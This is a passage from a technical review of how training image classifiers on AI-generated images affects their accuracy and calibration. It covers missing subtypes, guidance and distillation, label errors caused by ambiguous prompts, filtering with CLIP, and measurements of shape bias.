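The classifier is right on only 16% of huskies, yet its mean confidence on them is 0.96, the same as on every other group. Dividing the score by 4 lowers that confidence to 0.84, still 0.68 above the accuracy. No other divisor solves the problem, because a two-class classifier always has a confidence of at least 0.5 in its prediction, which keeps the gap for huskies at 0.34 or more. A divisor large enough to get near that limit would also push every other prediction close to 0.5, making the confidences useless.

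An overall average hides most of this. Huskies are 5% of all photographs, so total accuracy falls only from 84% to 81%, and the overall calibration gap after dividing by 4 is just 0.03. A slightly larger divisor would close that gap, but only by making the classifier underconfident on ordinary dogs and wolves to offset its overconfidence on huskies.

At $x = -1$, a classifier trained on real photographs would have a confidence of 0.82 in "wolf", because some of the training photographs that look like this are labeled "dog". The classifier trained only on generated images has a confidence of 0.9997 at the same point.

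The example makes classification harder than it is in practice, because with a single number per picture, no classifier can separate huskies from wolves, whatever its training data. Real photographs contain other clues, such as a collar or the shape of the tail, that a network could learn if its training images included huskies. Leaving out a subtype therefore usually hurts both accuracy and calibration.

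### Thirteen generators from 2022 to 2025

Adamkiewicz and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that recent generators produce overly typical images. They used each of thirteen generators to produce 500 images per class, as many as in the real comparison set. For the detailed prompts, they had the language model GPT-4.1-nano describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, then put the class name in front. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set of images for 80 epochs and tested it on the 50 real validation photographs of each class.

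With class names as prompts, accuracy on real photographs fell unevenly from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image. Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) outperformed Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2023), which reached 30.5%, and Lumina 2.0 (2025), at 24.7%, outperformed Flux-dev (2024).

One possible reason is that newer models often place the main object in the middle of the frame, clearly visible, against a blurry or plain background. Accuracy on real photographs rose with the generated images' coverage of the real training photographs in CLIP's feature space, and fell with density. Many of the weakest training sets combined high density with low coverage, as expected if a generator mostly produces images from a small region of typical ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Sana were low on both measures and seem to have a different problem, because their images appear to have moved away from real photographs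 altogether.

Prompts that described real photographs raised coverage considerably and lowered density, especially for the generators that did badly with class names. The paper's results section reports this fall in density, although its introduction describes a rise. The variety of the descriptions also mattered. With only 100 descriptions per class and five images generated from each, the generators that benefited most from descriptions gained less from additional images.

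Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on real photographs did fairly well on generated images, while classifiers trained on images generated from class names did badly on real photographs. The one-dimensional example reproduces part of this asymmetry. A wolf-and-dog classifier trained on real photographs would get 98% of the generated images right, because they lie far from the boundary, while one trained on generated images gets 84% of real photographs right. But no classifier could do better than 84% on the real photographs in this example, so training on typical images causes no loss of accuracy there. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found a very large loss, so something else must be wrong with the images, such as missing subtypes. Their tests also suggest faulty textures and fine detail.

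After each epoch, the researchers measured the loss on held-out images from the same source as the training set and kept the version of the network with the lowest loss. The loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy, so this procedure selects the version whose confidence best fits generated images, and real photographs have no influence on the choice.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* describes an extreme case, a classifier deliberately trained on correctly labeled generated images and wrongly labeled real ones. Someone who compared models only on generated images would not notice that this one fails on real photographs. The paper notes that such a network would almost certainly never arise in normal training. It also reports that a neural network can tell real images from generated ones with very high confidence, even when people cannot, so a classifier has plenty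 of cues that could lead it to treat the two differently.

### Fast generators with and without guidance

In October 2026, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Useful*, tested a way to restore variety. They worked with distilled generators, which imitate a slower base model in far fewer steps. These are attractive for making large training sets, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues had already found that they often produce worse training data than the full versions:

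| Generator | Accuracy on its own images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 83.2% | 30.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo (distilled) | 99.2% | 10.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.6% | 28.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo (distilled) | 97.6% | 15.0% |
| Flux-dev | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Flux-schnell (distilled) | 94.4% | 16.1% |

Bartkowiak and colleagues changed only the first step of the fast generator. They ran the slow base model without guidance, saved its half-finished image, and trained a small add-on to make the fast generator jump straight from the starting noise to that point. They then switched off the add-on, and the unchanged fast generator finished the image. To measure the effect, they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 500 generated images for each of 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on real photographs. The prompts placed class names in eight simple templates.

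The add-on raised accuracy from 17.1% to 43.8% compared with the released version of FLUX.2-klein, a four-step generator. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to 43.7% with SD-Turbo and from 14.0% to 35.1% with Z-Image-Turbo. Training on the same number of real photographs gave 77.1%, so more than half of the gap to real data remained for all three generators.

Another experiment varied the base model's guidance when generating the add-on's training targets, which isolates the effect of guidance better than comparing different generators. On FLUX.2-klein, with other settings identical, unguided targets gave 43.2%, targets at guidance 2 gave 31.5%, and targets at guidance 4, the model's default, gave 20.1%. Guided targets also recovered little of the lost variety, improving recall at most a quarter as much as unguided targets did across the three generators.

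Guidance lowers accuracy mostly when it is applied early in sampling. Guiding the base model only in the first 10 of its 50 steps lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, compared with 21.4 points for guidance throughout. Guidance after step 20 did not lower accuracy. Guidance also hurt accuracy with older generators. Lowering the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 7.5 to 2 raised accuracy from 32.9% to 52.1%.

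Generating more images did little to make up for the missing variety. Going from 100 to 3,000 images per class raised accuracy from 12.6% to 19.5% with the released FLUX.2-klein, and from 24.4% to 57.0% with the add-on. Both classifiers trained for 100 epochs at every size, so the larger sets also involved more training steps.

Lower guidance does not always help. In a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 100 images per class and prompts written by a language model, the unguided base of FLUX.2-klein scored 13.5% and the released fast version scored 16.0%. Varied prompts can supply some of the variety that guidance removes. With captions of real photographs as prompts, the fast version reached 55.0% on the 100 classes, so the add-on had much less room to improve the result.

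The results strongly support the claim that guidance and distillation make training images less useful, and that lost variety is a large part of the reason. But none of these experiments measured confidence, so they don't show what happened to calibration. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 44% to 17% could also become much less confident, so its ECE might hardly change. As the one-dimensional example suggests, confidence could also change a great deal while accuracy does not. Recording the mean confidence of the classifiers already trained could settle this with little extra work. Even then, the result would need careful interpretation, because Bartkowiak and colleagues trained with label smoothing, which holds confidence down by lowering the label of the correct class from 1 to about 0.9 and spreading the rest over the other classes.

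### Adding ambiguous images on purpose

If a lack of ambiguous training images causes overconfidence, adding them should reduce it. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this idea. In the wolf-and-dog example, its method would amount to generating images near the boundary and labeling one at $x = 0.25$ as 62% dog and 38% wolf.

Their method, calibration-aware semantic mixing, has three stages:

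1. **Generate in-between images.** A diffusion model trained on class labels receives a mixture of two classes, such as 70% cat and 30% dog, in place of a single class. The researchers generate a series of images from the same starting noise with different mixtures, so the layout stays similar while the animal gradually changes.
2. **Correct the labels.** An image made from a 70/30 mixture may still look entirely like a cat. The researchers therefore compute where the image falls between an average cat and an average dog in CLIP's feature space, and convert that position into a new pair of probabilities.
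3. **Train on both kinds of image.** The classifier learns from the real images with hard labels and the usual loss, and from the generated images with soft labels and a squared-error loss. The researchers prove that when a network cannot tell two similar images apart, the usual loss pulls its confidence toward the sharper of their two labels, while squared error treats the labels evenly.

The CIFAR-100 experiment added 158,400 such generated images to the real training set. The table shows how leaving out or replacing parts of the method affected a ResNet-50.

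| Added to the real training images | Loss for added images | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.5% | 0.129 |
| Generated images with hard labels | Squared error | 79.2% | 0.108 |
| Pixel blends of two real images (mixup), soft labels | Usual loss | 78.5% | 0.087 |
| Pixel blends of two real images (mixup), soft labels | Squared error | 78.9% | 0.025 |
| Generated in-between images, uncorrected labels | Squared error | 78.9% | 0.052 |
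| Generated in-between images, corrected labels | Squared error | 78.8% | 0.013 |

The first row seems to come from a larger network, since the paper's main results list the same figures for a ResNet-101 and an ECE of 0.136 for the ResNet-50. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

Generated images with hard labels improved accuracy but left the classifier nearly as overconfident as before. Generated images that fall between classes, with corrected soft labels, cut ECE to about a tenth of its original value at almost the same accuracy. This fits the proposed cause well, since both sets came from the same kind of generator and differed mainly in whether the images were ambiguous and the labels soft.

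Two other rows weaken the case that the generator was necessary. Mixup with the squared-error loss reached an ECE of 0.025, so most of the improvement came from soft labels and a suitable loss, and the realistic in-between images added a smaller gain. The labels also have to be accurate. With the same loss but the generator's own mixing ratios as labels, ECE was 0.052, about twice mixup's.

The method also worked on the full ImageNet dataset, where it lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 0.091 to 0.013 and raised accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%. The best competing method had an ECE of 0.015, so the calibration advantage over other specialized training methods was small. When Luo and colleagues cut the number of training steps on CIFAR-10 to match methods that add no images, one competitor had a slightly lower ECE (0.008 versus 0.009).

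All of these classifiers also trained on real photographs, which supplied the ambiguous cases, so the hard-label row is not evidence that training only on generated images is harmless. No one seems to have trained classifiers on generated images alone, with and without deliberately ambiguous ones, and compared their ECEs on real photographs.

### Unseen subtypes in real photographs

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) studied a close counterpart of the husky problem in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained classifiers to recognize broad categories such as "dog" or "big cat" from some of their subtypes, then tested them on subtypes of the same categories that were missing from the training set. All the images were real photographs, so the results show the effect of missing subtypes without the other faults of generated images.

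Their largest experiment used 25 broad ImageNet categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 held back. A ResNet-50 was right on 91.0% of new images of familiar subtypes, with a mean confidence of 0.934. On unseen subtypes, its accuracy fell to 60.7%, but its mean confidence fell only to 0.823, and ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.217. The same pattern appeared in all 22 combinations of dataset and network they tried, although the effect was milder on iNaturalist, where the training set covered thousands of species.

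Ordinary image damage lowers confidence more than unseen subtypes do. The researchers added noise, blur and other corruptions to the familiar images until accuracy had fallen by as much as it did on unseen subtypes. Averaged over four datasets, mean confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images and by 9.9 on unseen subtypes. A husky that looks like a clear, sharp wolf does little to lower the network's confidence.

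The effect depended strongly on how many subtypes of a category were in training:

| Category | Subtypes in training | Accuracy, familiar subtypes | Accuracy, unseen subtypes | ECE, unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% | 0.806 |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% | 0.600 |
| Fruit | 13 | 92.7% | 71.7% | 0.114 |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% | 0.035 |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 0.022 |

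These categories differ in other ways too, so Su and colleagues also ran a controlled version, drawing a fixed number of training images per category from one, two, three or four subtypes. On unseen subtypes, going from one training subtype to four raised accuracy from 26.1% to 45.8% and lowered ECE from 0.325 to 0.258. This experiment is the nearest real-image equivalent of a generator that produces many images of few subtypes, and it suggests that narrow training sets cause overconfidence even when the images are free of generation flaws.

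Temperature scaling gave limited help. A divisor fitted on familiar subtypes lowered the ResNet-50's ECE on unseen subtypes from 0.217 to 0.178. Fitting the divisor on the unseen subtypes themselves, which is impossible in practice because it requires their labels, brought their ECE down to between 0.02 and 0.05 across the datasets. Unlike in the husky example, a large enough divisor can match average confidence to accuracy here, because with 25 categories confidence can fall well below 0.5. But the same divisor made the network underconfident on familiar subtypes and raised their ECE to about 0.10, so no single divisor worked for both groups.

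A system could use a separate divisor for images of unseen subtypes if it could identify them. None of the three standard scores tested for spotting unfamiliar inputs was reliable enough to do this. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, low confidence flagged only 12% to 16% of images of unseen subtypes on the three ImageNet-based datasets, and 6% on iNaturalist.

Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the problem. The increase in ECE from familiar to unseen subtypes fell from 0.192 to 0.128, mainly because confidence dropped further on the unseen ones. A classifier trained from scratch on only generated images lacks this advantage. The coverage figures indicate only indirectly how often text-to-image models leave out whole subtypes, because they count every real image with no generated neighbor, whether the cause is a missing subtype, an unusual pose or an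 odd background.

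## Generated images that carry the wrong label

Some generated images do not show the class named in their prompt, but they are still labeled with it.

### How a prompt becomes a false label

The simplest cause is a class name with two meanings. In ImageNet a papillon is a breed of toy dog, but the word is also French for butterfly, and Stable Diffusion drew butterflies when Sariyildiz and colleagues used the word as a prompt. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) asked for a drake, meaning a male duck, and got images of the performer Drake. They attribute this to the generator's bias toward likely images, and popular culture helps determine which images are likely.

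Image generators sometimes show both meanings of an ambiguous word in one picture. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) discusses this behavior for words such as "bat" and "bow". Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, measured how often it happens in eleven newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. They made 50 images for each of 171 ambiguous words, and human raters judged about 5% of the images to mix meanings. That figure excludes images that show only an unintended meaning, such as the cartoon character that "stitch" often produced.

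Generators also leave out objects named in the prompt. *Diverse and Tailored Image Generation for Zero-shot Multi-label Classification* (Zhang, Yuan and Huang, 2024) shows images from two-object prompts in which a cup appears without the keyboard and a cake without the dog. A classifier that has to list every object would learn from the first image to report a keyboard when only a cup is present. Single-object prompts can fail in the same way, as when Sariyildiz and colleagues added a background scene to the class name and some images showed the scene without the object.

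In other cases the generator produces a lookalike instead of the labeled class. Marwood and colleagues' prompt for "nail" gave screws, nuts and bolts. The error can also be subtler. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing and two sets of wheels at the rear, but Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* that generated A320s often had the wrong engines or wheels. These images show an airliner, but not the labeled model. Rare species and products are probably most at risk, since the generator was trained on the fewest pictures of them.

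A generated image can show the right object in the wrong style. When Sariyildiz and colleagues used the prompt "pirate ship", they got illustrations instead of photographs. The label is still correct, so this is more a distribution shift than a label error, and it can help accuracy on images that aren't photographs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding a dictionary definition to each prompt made the generated images more photographic. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 43.1% to 47.9%, but accuracy on the cartoons and paintings of ImageNet-R fell from 51.7% to 41.2%.

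### How many labels are wrong

Marwood and colleagues came closest to a large count of mislabeled generated images, using a classifier trained on real photographs to check them. The classifier correctly labeled 80.8% of real ImageNet photographs. On 50 Stable Diffusion 1.5 images per class, it agreed with the prompt 68.5% of the time. The researchers then reviewed the 300 classes with the lowest agreement and reworded the 105 names whose only problem was ambiguity. Agreement rose to 72.2%. Since only those 105 classes had changed, their agreement must have risen by about 35 points on average.

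The remaining disagreement doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because the judge also makes mistakes, especially on unusual pictures. When the researchers lowered guidance from 7.5 to 2.5, agreement fell to 59.2%, but a classifier trained on the images correctly classified 43.4% of real photographs, up from 26.3%. Rewording the ambiguous names had raised that accuracy by only 3.3 points, so ambiguity explains a small part of the accuracy gap between training on generated images and training on real ones.

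Generated images can also have more reliable labels than real ones. *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* (2025) uses generated images as reference points for correcting mislabeled real photographs. This is reasonable when the real labels are poor and the class names are clear, but risky when a class name is ambiguous, like "drake".

### Random errors lower confidence

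Suppose each label is wrong with probability $e$, and a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other $K-1$ classes. If a picture belongs to a given class with true probability $p$, the probability that it carries that class's label is

$$q = (1-e)\,p + \frac{e\,(1-p)}{K-1}$$

The first term covers pictures of the class that kept their label, and the second covers pictures of other classes that received it by mistake. A classifier that learns the training labels perfectly will have confidence $q$. With ten classes and 10% errors:

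| True probability | Learned confidence | Overconfidence gap on clean real images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | −0.06 |

If a random 10% of generated images carry the wrong label, a classifier that learns this error rate will never have confidence above 0.9, even on an unmistakable picture. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not suffer, but the classifier ends up underconfident on real images. Label smoothing deliberately produces almost the same effect. A large network that trains for long enough can instead memorize its mislabeled images, and its confidence can then exceed 0.9.

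### Systematic errors do the opposite

Label errors in generated images are seldom uniformly random. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) contrasts uniformly random label errors with those in images from web searches, where mislabeled images tend to resemble the class they are labeled as. A misinterpreted prompt produces even more regular errors, since it can make most or all of a class's images wrong in the same way.

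Suppose a classifier is trained on ten equally common classes that are easy to tell apart, and every picture labeled "drake" shows the performer instead of the duck, so 10% of the labels are wrong. On real photographs, the classifier recognizes the other nine classes with confidence near 1. It has never seen a duck labeled "drake", so it assigns real ducks to some other class, perhaps "goose", and its accuracy is 90%. If it is equally confident on the ducks, its mean confidence is near 1 and the overconfidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is about +0.10, compared with −0.10 for the same number of random errors.

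A classifier trained on images with both random label errors and one consistently mislabeled class, such as ducks, could look well calibrated while being underconfident on nine classes and always wrong on the tenth. The random errors would lower its confidence to about 0.9 on every class, and misclassifying every duck would lower its overall accuracy to 0.9, so its ECE would be close to zero.

Mislabeled images do different damage when they show another class in the dataset. ImageNet has both "screw" and "nail" classes. If every "nail" picture showed a screw, half of all screw pictures would be labeled "screw" and half "nail". Confidence above 0.5 on real screws would then be unjustified, and the training set would contain no pictures of nails.

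### The two cranes

ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a wading bird and a construction machine. If the prompt is the class name alone, both classes get the same prompt and therefore the same mixture of birds and machines. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that this prompt produces picture $x$. With equally many images in each class, and leaving the other 998 classes aside,

$$P(\text{bird class} \mid x) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,g(x)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,g(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(x)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

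The training data contain no information about which crane is which, so no classifier can justify more than 50% confidence in either for any picture, even a perfect photograph. A classifier that reports 50% would be right on half of all real cranes, so it would be calibrated but no better than guessing.

In practice, a network that memorizes the labels of its training pictures might reach a confidence of 0.9 on new cranes while being right only half the time. The mixture of pictures under a label may also be lopsided. *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a plain prompt that produces machines for the bird class "crane". If the prompt produced only machines, no training picture labeled "crane" would resemble the real bird, and the classifier might confidently call it a heron.

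Classifiers that use no generated images also make errors when two classes share a name. *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) tested a method that matches photographs to written descriptions of each class. For a machine and a bird with the same name, a baseline recognized 0% of the machines and 46% of the birds. Descriptions based on the exact meaning of each class raised these figures to 76% and 78%.

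Adding a parent category to the prompt works for the same reason. "Crane, wading bird" and "crane, construction machine" produce different pictures, so $g(x)$ is no longer the same for both classes and the probability can move from one half toward 0 or 1. Sariyildiz and colleagues needed no real images because they took the parent categories from WordNet, a dictionary database that links every ImageNet class to one specific meaning. Adding "toy spaniel" to "papillon" produced images of dogs, and adding "ship" to "pirate ship" produced more natural-looking images.

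Adding parent categories to the prompts raised average accuracy over 100 classes from 43.1% to 46.9% at the default guidance of 7.5, but made almost no difference at guidance 2.0 (63.5% without them and 63.4% with them). Longer prompts and low guidance both make the images more varied, so much of the gain at 7.5 may have come from variety instead of corrected meanings. The average could still hide a large benefit for a few ambiguous classes.

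For datasets without such a dictionary, Yu and colleagues had a language model list the possible meanings of each class name, then used CLIP to choose the meaning that best matched real photographs of the class. For the bird, this was "a large long-legged bird".

### Filtering with CLIP

To catch the remaining errors, researchers usually have CLIP score how well each finished picture matches a text such as "a photo of a flute". Geng and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 30% of images in each class, so they had to generate more than three images for every one they used.

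Pictures with several objects need an extra step. If softmax is applied across all classes, a cup and a keyboard that are equally visible can each get a probability of at most 0.5, so both may fall below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each requested object only with the classes that should be absent. They kept a picture if every requested object passed a threshold and ranked above all the absent classes.

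The evidence that CLIP filtering helps is mixed. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto et al. (2024) added Stable Diffusion images to real training sets to prepare classifiers for new visual styles and backgrounds. They removed images that scored badly for either the class or the intended setting, but found no consistent or substantial gain, whereas earlier studies had. They suggest that the results differ because newer generators make fewer errors or because their tasks differ from the earlier ones.

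In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues compared generated and real training images on five recognition tasks. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and searched LAION-2B, the collection of web images on which Stable Diffusion was trained, for real images that fit each class. They filtered both sets with CLIP and fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on each. At equal size, the real images matched or beat the generated ones on all five tasks. For aircraft models, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, and the same number of real ones raised it to 82.7%.

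CLIP scored the generated images as high as the real ones or higher. Three generated "flutes" that were obviously wrong to a person scored 0.263, 0.265 and 0.285, while a score of 0.249 was enough to put a real image in the top 30% of retrieved flutes. A filter with that threshold would keep all three generated images and discard most of the real ones.

The likely reason is that the filter and the generator make the same mistakes, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts. Marwood and colleagues' results for the class "nail" are an example. They checked which of the 1,000 class prompts lay closest to each image in CLIP's representation. The closest prompt was "nail" for 58% of real photographs of nails and for 84% of the generated screws and bolts.

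Wrong content only partly explains why models trained on the generated aircraft images did worse. Geng and colleagues also added generator flaws to real photographs by partly covering them with noise and using Stable Diffusion to restore them. Training on these photographs lowered accuracy on aircraft at every noise strength. But at a moderate strength, where the engines were still correct, the resulting models were clearly better than those trained on fully generated images.

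Yuan and colleagues also retrieved real images from Stable Diffusion's training data. These did best on one of four style-transfer benchmarks but worse than images generated from text prompts on two others. Retrieval requires access to the generator's training data, which most developers keep private.

Filtering for high scores could also add to overconfidence, because the images that best fit a class name are likely to be the most typical ones. This is an inference, since Geng and colleagues measured only accuracy.

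### Questions for a vision-language model

Newer filters ask models questions about each image instead of using a similarity score. *SafeFix* (2025) describes one that shows each image to two vision-language models, asks whether the object has the requested attributes and whether it fits the label, and keeps the image only if every answer is yes. *BlendFusion* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated images, using a model to reject extreme close-ups, badly cut-off objects and anything the model cannot identify.

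Kaskov and colleagues' study allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of filter, but only for detecting images that mix two meanings. Against human ratings, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL reached an AUROC of 0.83 when its prompt broke the task into steps, and about 0.72 with a single direct question, which was no better than the best CLIP-style score. The model's verdicts agreed with people's on 92% of images, less than the roughly 95% that approving every image would have given.

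A filter should also prioritize correct labels over realism. In *Does Feasibility Matter?*, Liu, Bader and Kim (2025) edited real photographs of pets, aircraft and cars to give them backgrounds, colors and textures that were either plausible or implausible, such as an oil rig as the background for a terrier. Whether the edits were plausible mostly changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. The largest exception among backgrounds was aircraft, with 86.8% accuracy for plausible backgrounds and 85.0% for implausible ones.

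### Generating from real photographs

A more direct remedy is to give the generator a real picture of the class along with its name. A photograph of a wading bird, for example, shows that "crane" means the bird and not the machine. Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025) did this in *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation*, using a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts a CLIP representation of an image as well as text. This largely removed wrong meanings and styles, but the generated pictures looked too much like the real ones.

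To restore variety, the researchers randomly blanked out part of the image representation. They settled on 40%, because the outputs were near-copies of the photograph when nothing was blanked and the old errors came back when everything was. Their best version also combined the representations of two photographs from the same class. In a trial on 90 ImageNet classes with very uneven numbers of real images, it raised accuracy by about four points over using a plain photograph, and by about eight points for the classes with the fewest real images.

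The method needs correctly labeled photographs of every class, though a few per class may be enough, since the rarest classes in the full benchmark had only five. Starting from a real photograph can also limit the generator when the goal is to produce images unlike those available. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on new visual styles, generating from text alone often worked better than editing a real image.

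## Shape and texture cues learned from generated images

Even with varied pictures and correct labels, a network can learn the wrong visual cues. It can recognize a cat by its outline or by its fur. If a generator draws outlines well and fur badly, a network trained on its images may learn little about real fur. Models trained only on generated images score high on the standard test of preference for shape over texture, but a high score is not evidence that they have learned objects better.

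### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to fill a cat's outline with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified the original photograph as a tabby cat and the repainted one as an Indian elephant, but people still saw a cat.

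The full test has 1,280 such images covering 16 everyday categories. The researchers used only source pictures that four standard networks had all classified correctly, so that a network's answer would reflect its preference between two cues it could recognize separately. The score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images that the network classifies by their shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number it classifies by their texture. Answers that match neither cue do not count. People scored 96%, the ResNet-50 scored 22%, and the other three networks scored between 17% and 43%.

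Geirhos and colleagues then re-rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. It also handled almost every kind of image distortion better than the ordinary network, with blur as the exception. They credited this to its reliance on shape, and many later papers treat shape bias as a sign of robustness.

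Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced the networks' preference for texture over shape mainly to the training images. Networks trained on images with conflicting shape and texture learned to name the shape at least as easily as the texture. Adding color distortion, blur and noise to ordinary ImageNet training, cropping the images less severely and training for longer raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%. Training on generated images instead of photographs could plausibly shift shape bias as well.

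### What the score hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The score can also rise simply because the network has become worse at recognizing textures. In the table below, the first two rows are Hermann and colleagues' measurements, and the third is a hypothetical network that recognizes shapes no better than the network in the first row.

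| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-50, altered images and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% |
| Hypothetical network that has lost most texture cues | 11.7% | 7.1% | 81.2% | 62.2% |

The last two networks share a score of 62.2%, although one recognizes more than three times as many shapes as the other.

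The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the networks can give. Kim and colleagues tested many ImageNet networks on the original images. When the networks could choose among all 1,000 classes, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time on average, a shape bias of about 0.16. When they could choose only among the test's own categories, they named the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%, a shape bias of about 0.40.

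Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the older finding. They note that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. They removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs instead of setting cues against each other. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes such as an ear or a wheel. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. On this evidence, the network depends mostly on small parts of objects, and its low shape bias is weak evidence of how much it needs texture.

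### Shape bias of generated-only models

Singh and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test on their thirteen models. SynCLIP had the highest shape bias of all, and SynViT-B beat every supervised and self-supervised model. SynCLR scored about the same as MoCo v3, which learned from real images. For the twelve versions of SynViT-B, the scores were:

| Prompt | 1 million images | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million |
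|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Class name and caption | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 80 templates | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The CLIP pair again gives the cleanest comparison with real images. At the largest size, the generated-only model had a shape bias of 0.58 and the real-image model 0.52, and the generated-only model was ahead at all four sizes. The gap is small compared with the effect of the test prompts. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) measured a shape bias of 80% for one CLIP model with a single sentence describing each class, and 57% for the same model with 80 sentences per class.

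Higher shape bias does not go with better accuracy or calibration across prompt types. The caption models had the highest accuracy and the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but also the lowest shape bias.

Singh and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result. The generated images may show a good variety of shapes, or they may vary so little in texture that the network has to learn mostly from shape.

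Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets*, found a clear case of high shape bias without better learning. Four of their six image sets came from untrained StyleGANv2 generative adversarial networks with random weights, one from a StyleGANv2 trained on computer-graphics patterns, and one from fractals. None of the images resembled photographs. The researchers trained networks on each set without labels, then measured shape bias by checking whether an image's five nearest neighbors in the network's representation shared its shape or its texture.

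Networks trained on the plainest random set had the highest shape bias. Its images looked the smoothest, and the researchers suggest that they contained too little fine texture for a network to learn from. When the networks were tested on small real photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, those trained on this set did not stand out. The best results came from the set made from graphics patterns, which was probably the most varied. These images are too unlike Stable Diffusion's for the results to settle anything about SynViT-B, but the results do show that missing texture can raise shape bias by itself.

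### Damaged texture and fine detail

Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested directly which parts of a generated image are useful for training. They compared classifiers trained on real and generated images after removing part of the information from both:

- **Structure only.** A depth-estimation model turned every picture into a map of distances, with no color or texture. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on these maps.
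- **Texture only.** A BagNet, a network that sees the picture only as separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels, trained on the ordinary images. It cannot use the overall shape of an object.
- **Coarse or fine content only.** Filters kept either the smooth, large-scale variation in each image or its sharp, small-scale detail.

Generated images fell short of real ones in every version. The gap was smaller for depth maps than for ordinary pictures, and larger for small patches. It was also larger for fine detail than for coarse content. Prompts that described real photographs improved the results for structure and coarse content but barely helped with texture or fine detail. The paper shows these gaps in scatter plots without exact figures. The depth model may smooth over faults in the generated objects, which would make their structure look better than it is.

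Part of the damage comes from the compression step in many generators, in which an encoder shrinks the image and a decoder turns it back into pixels. Researchers passed real training photographs through the encoder and decoder of three generators without generating new images, then trained classifiers on the results and tested them on unprocessed photographs.

| Training photographs | Full image | Coarse content only | Fine detail only |
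|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and decoder | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| Through SDXL's | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Through Flux's | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

Accuracy on fine detail fell by about 14 points for all three, including the newest. A better prompt cannot recover detail that the decoder fails to reproduce, which may be why captions helped so little on fine detail. Accuracy on full images fell by only two to three points. A classifier trained on images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from class names scored 45.5%, 27.5 points below the classifier trained on real images, so compression explains about a tenth of the gap.

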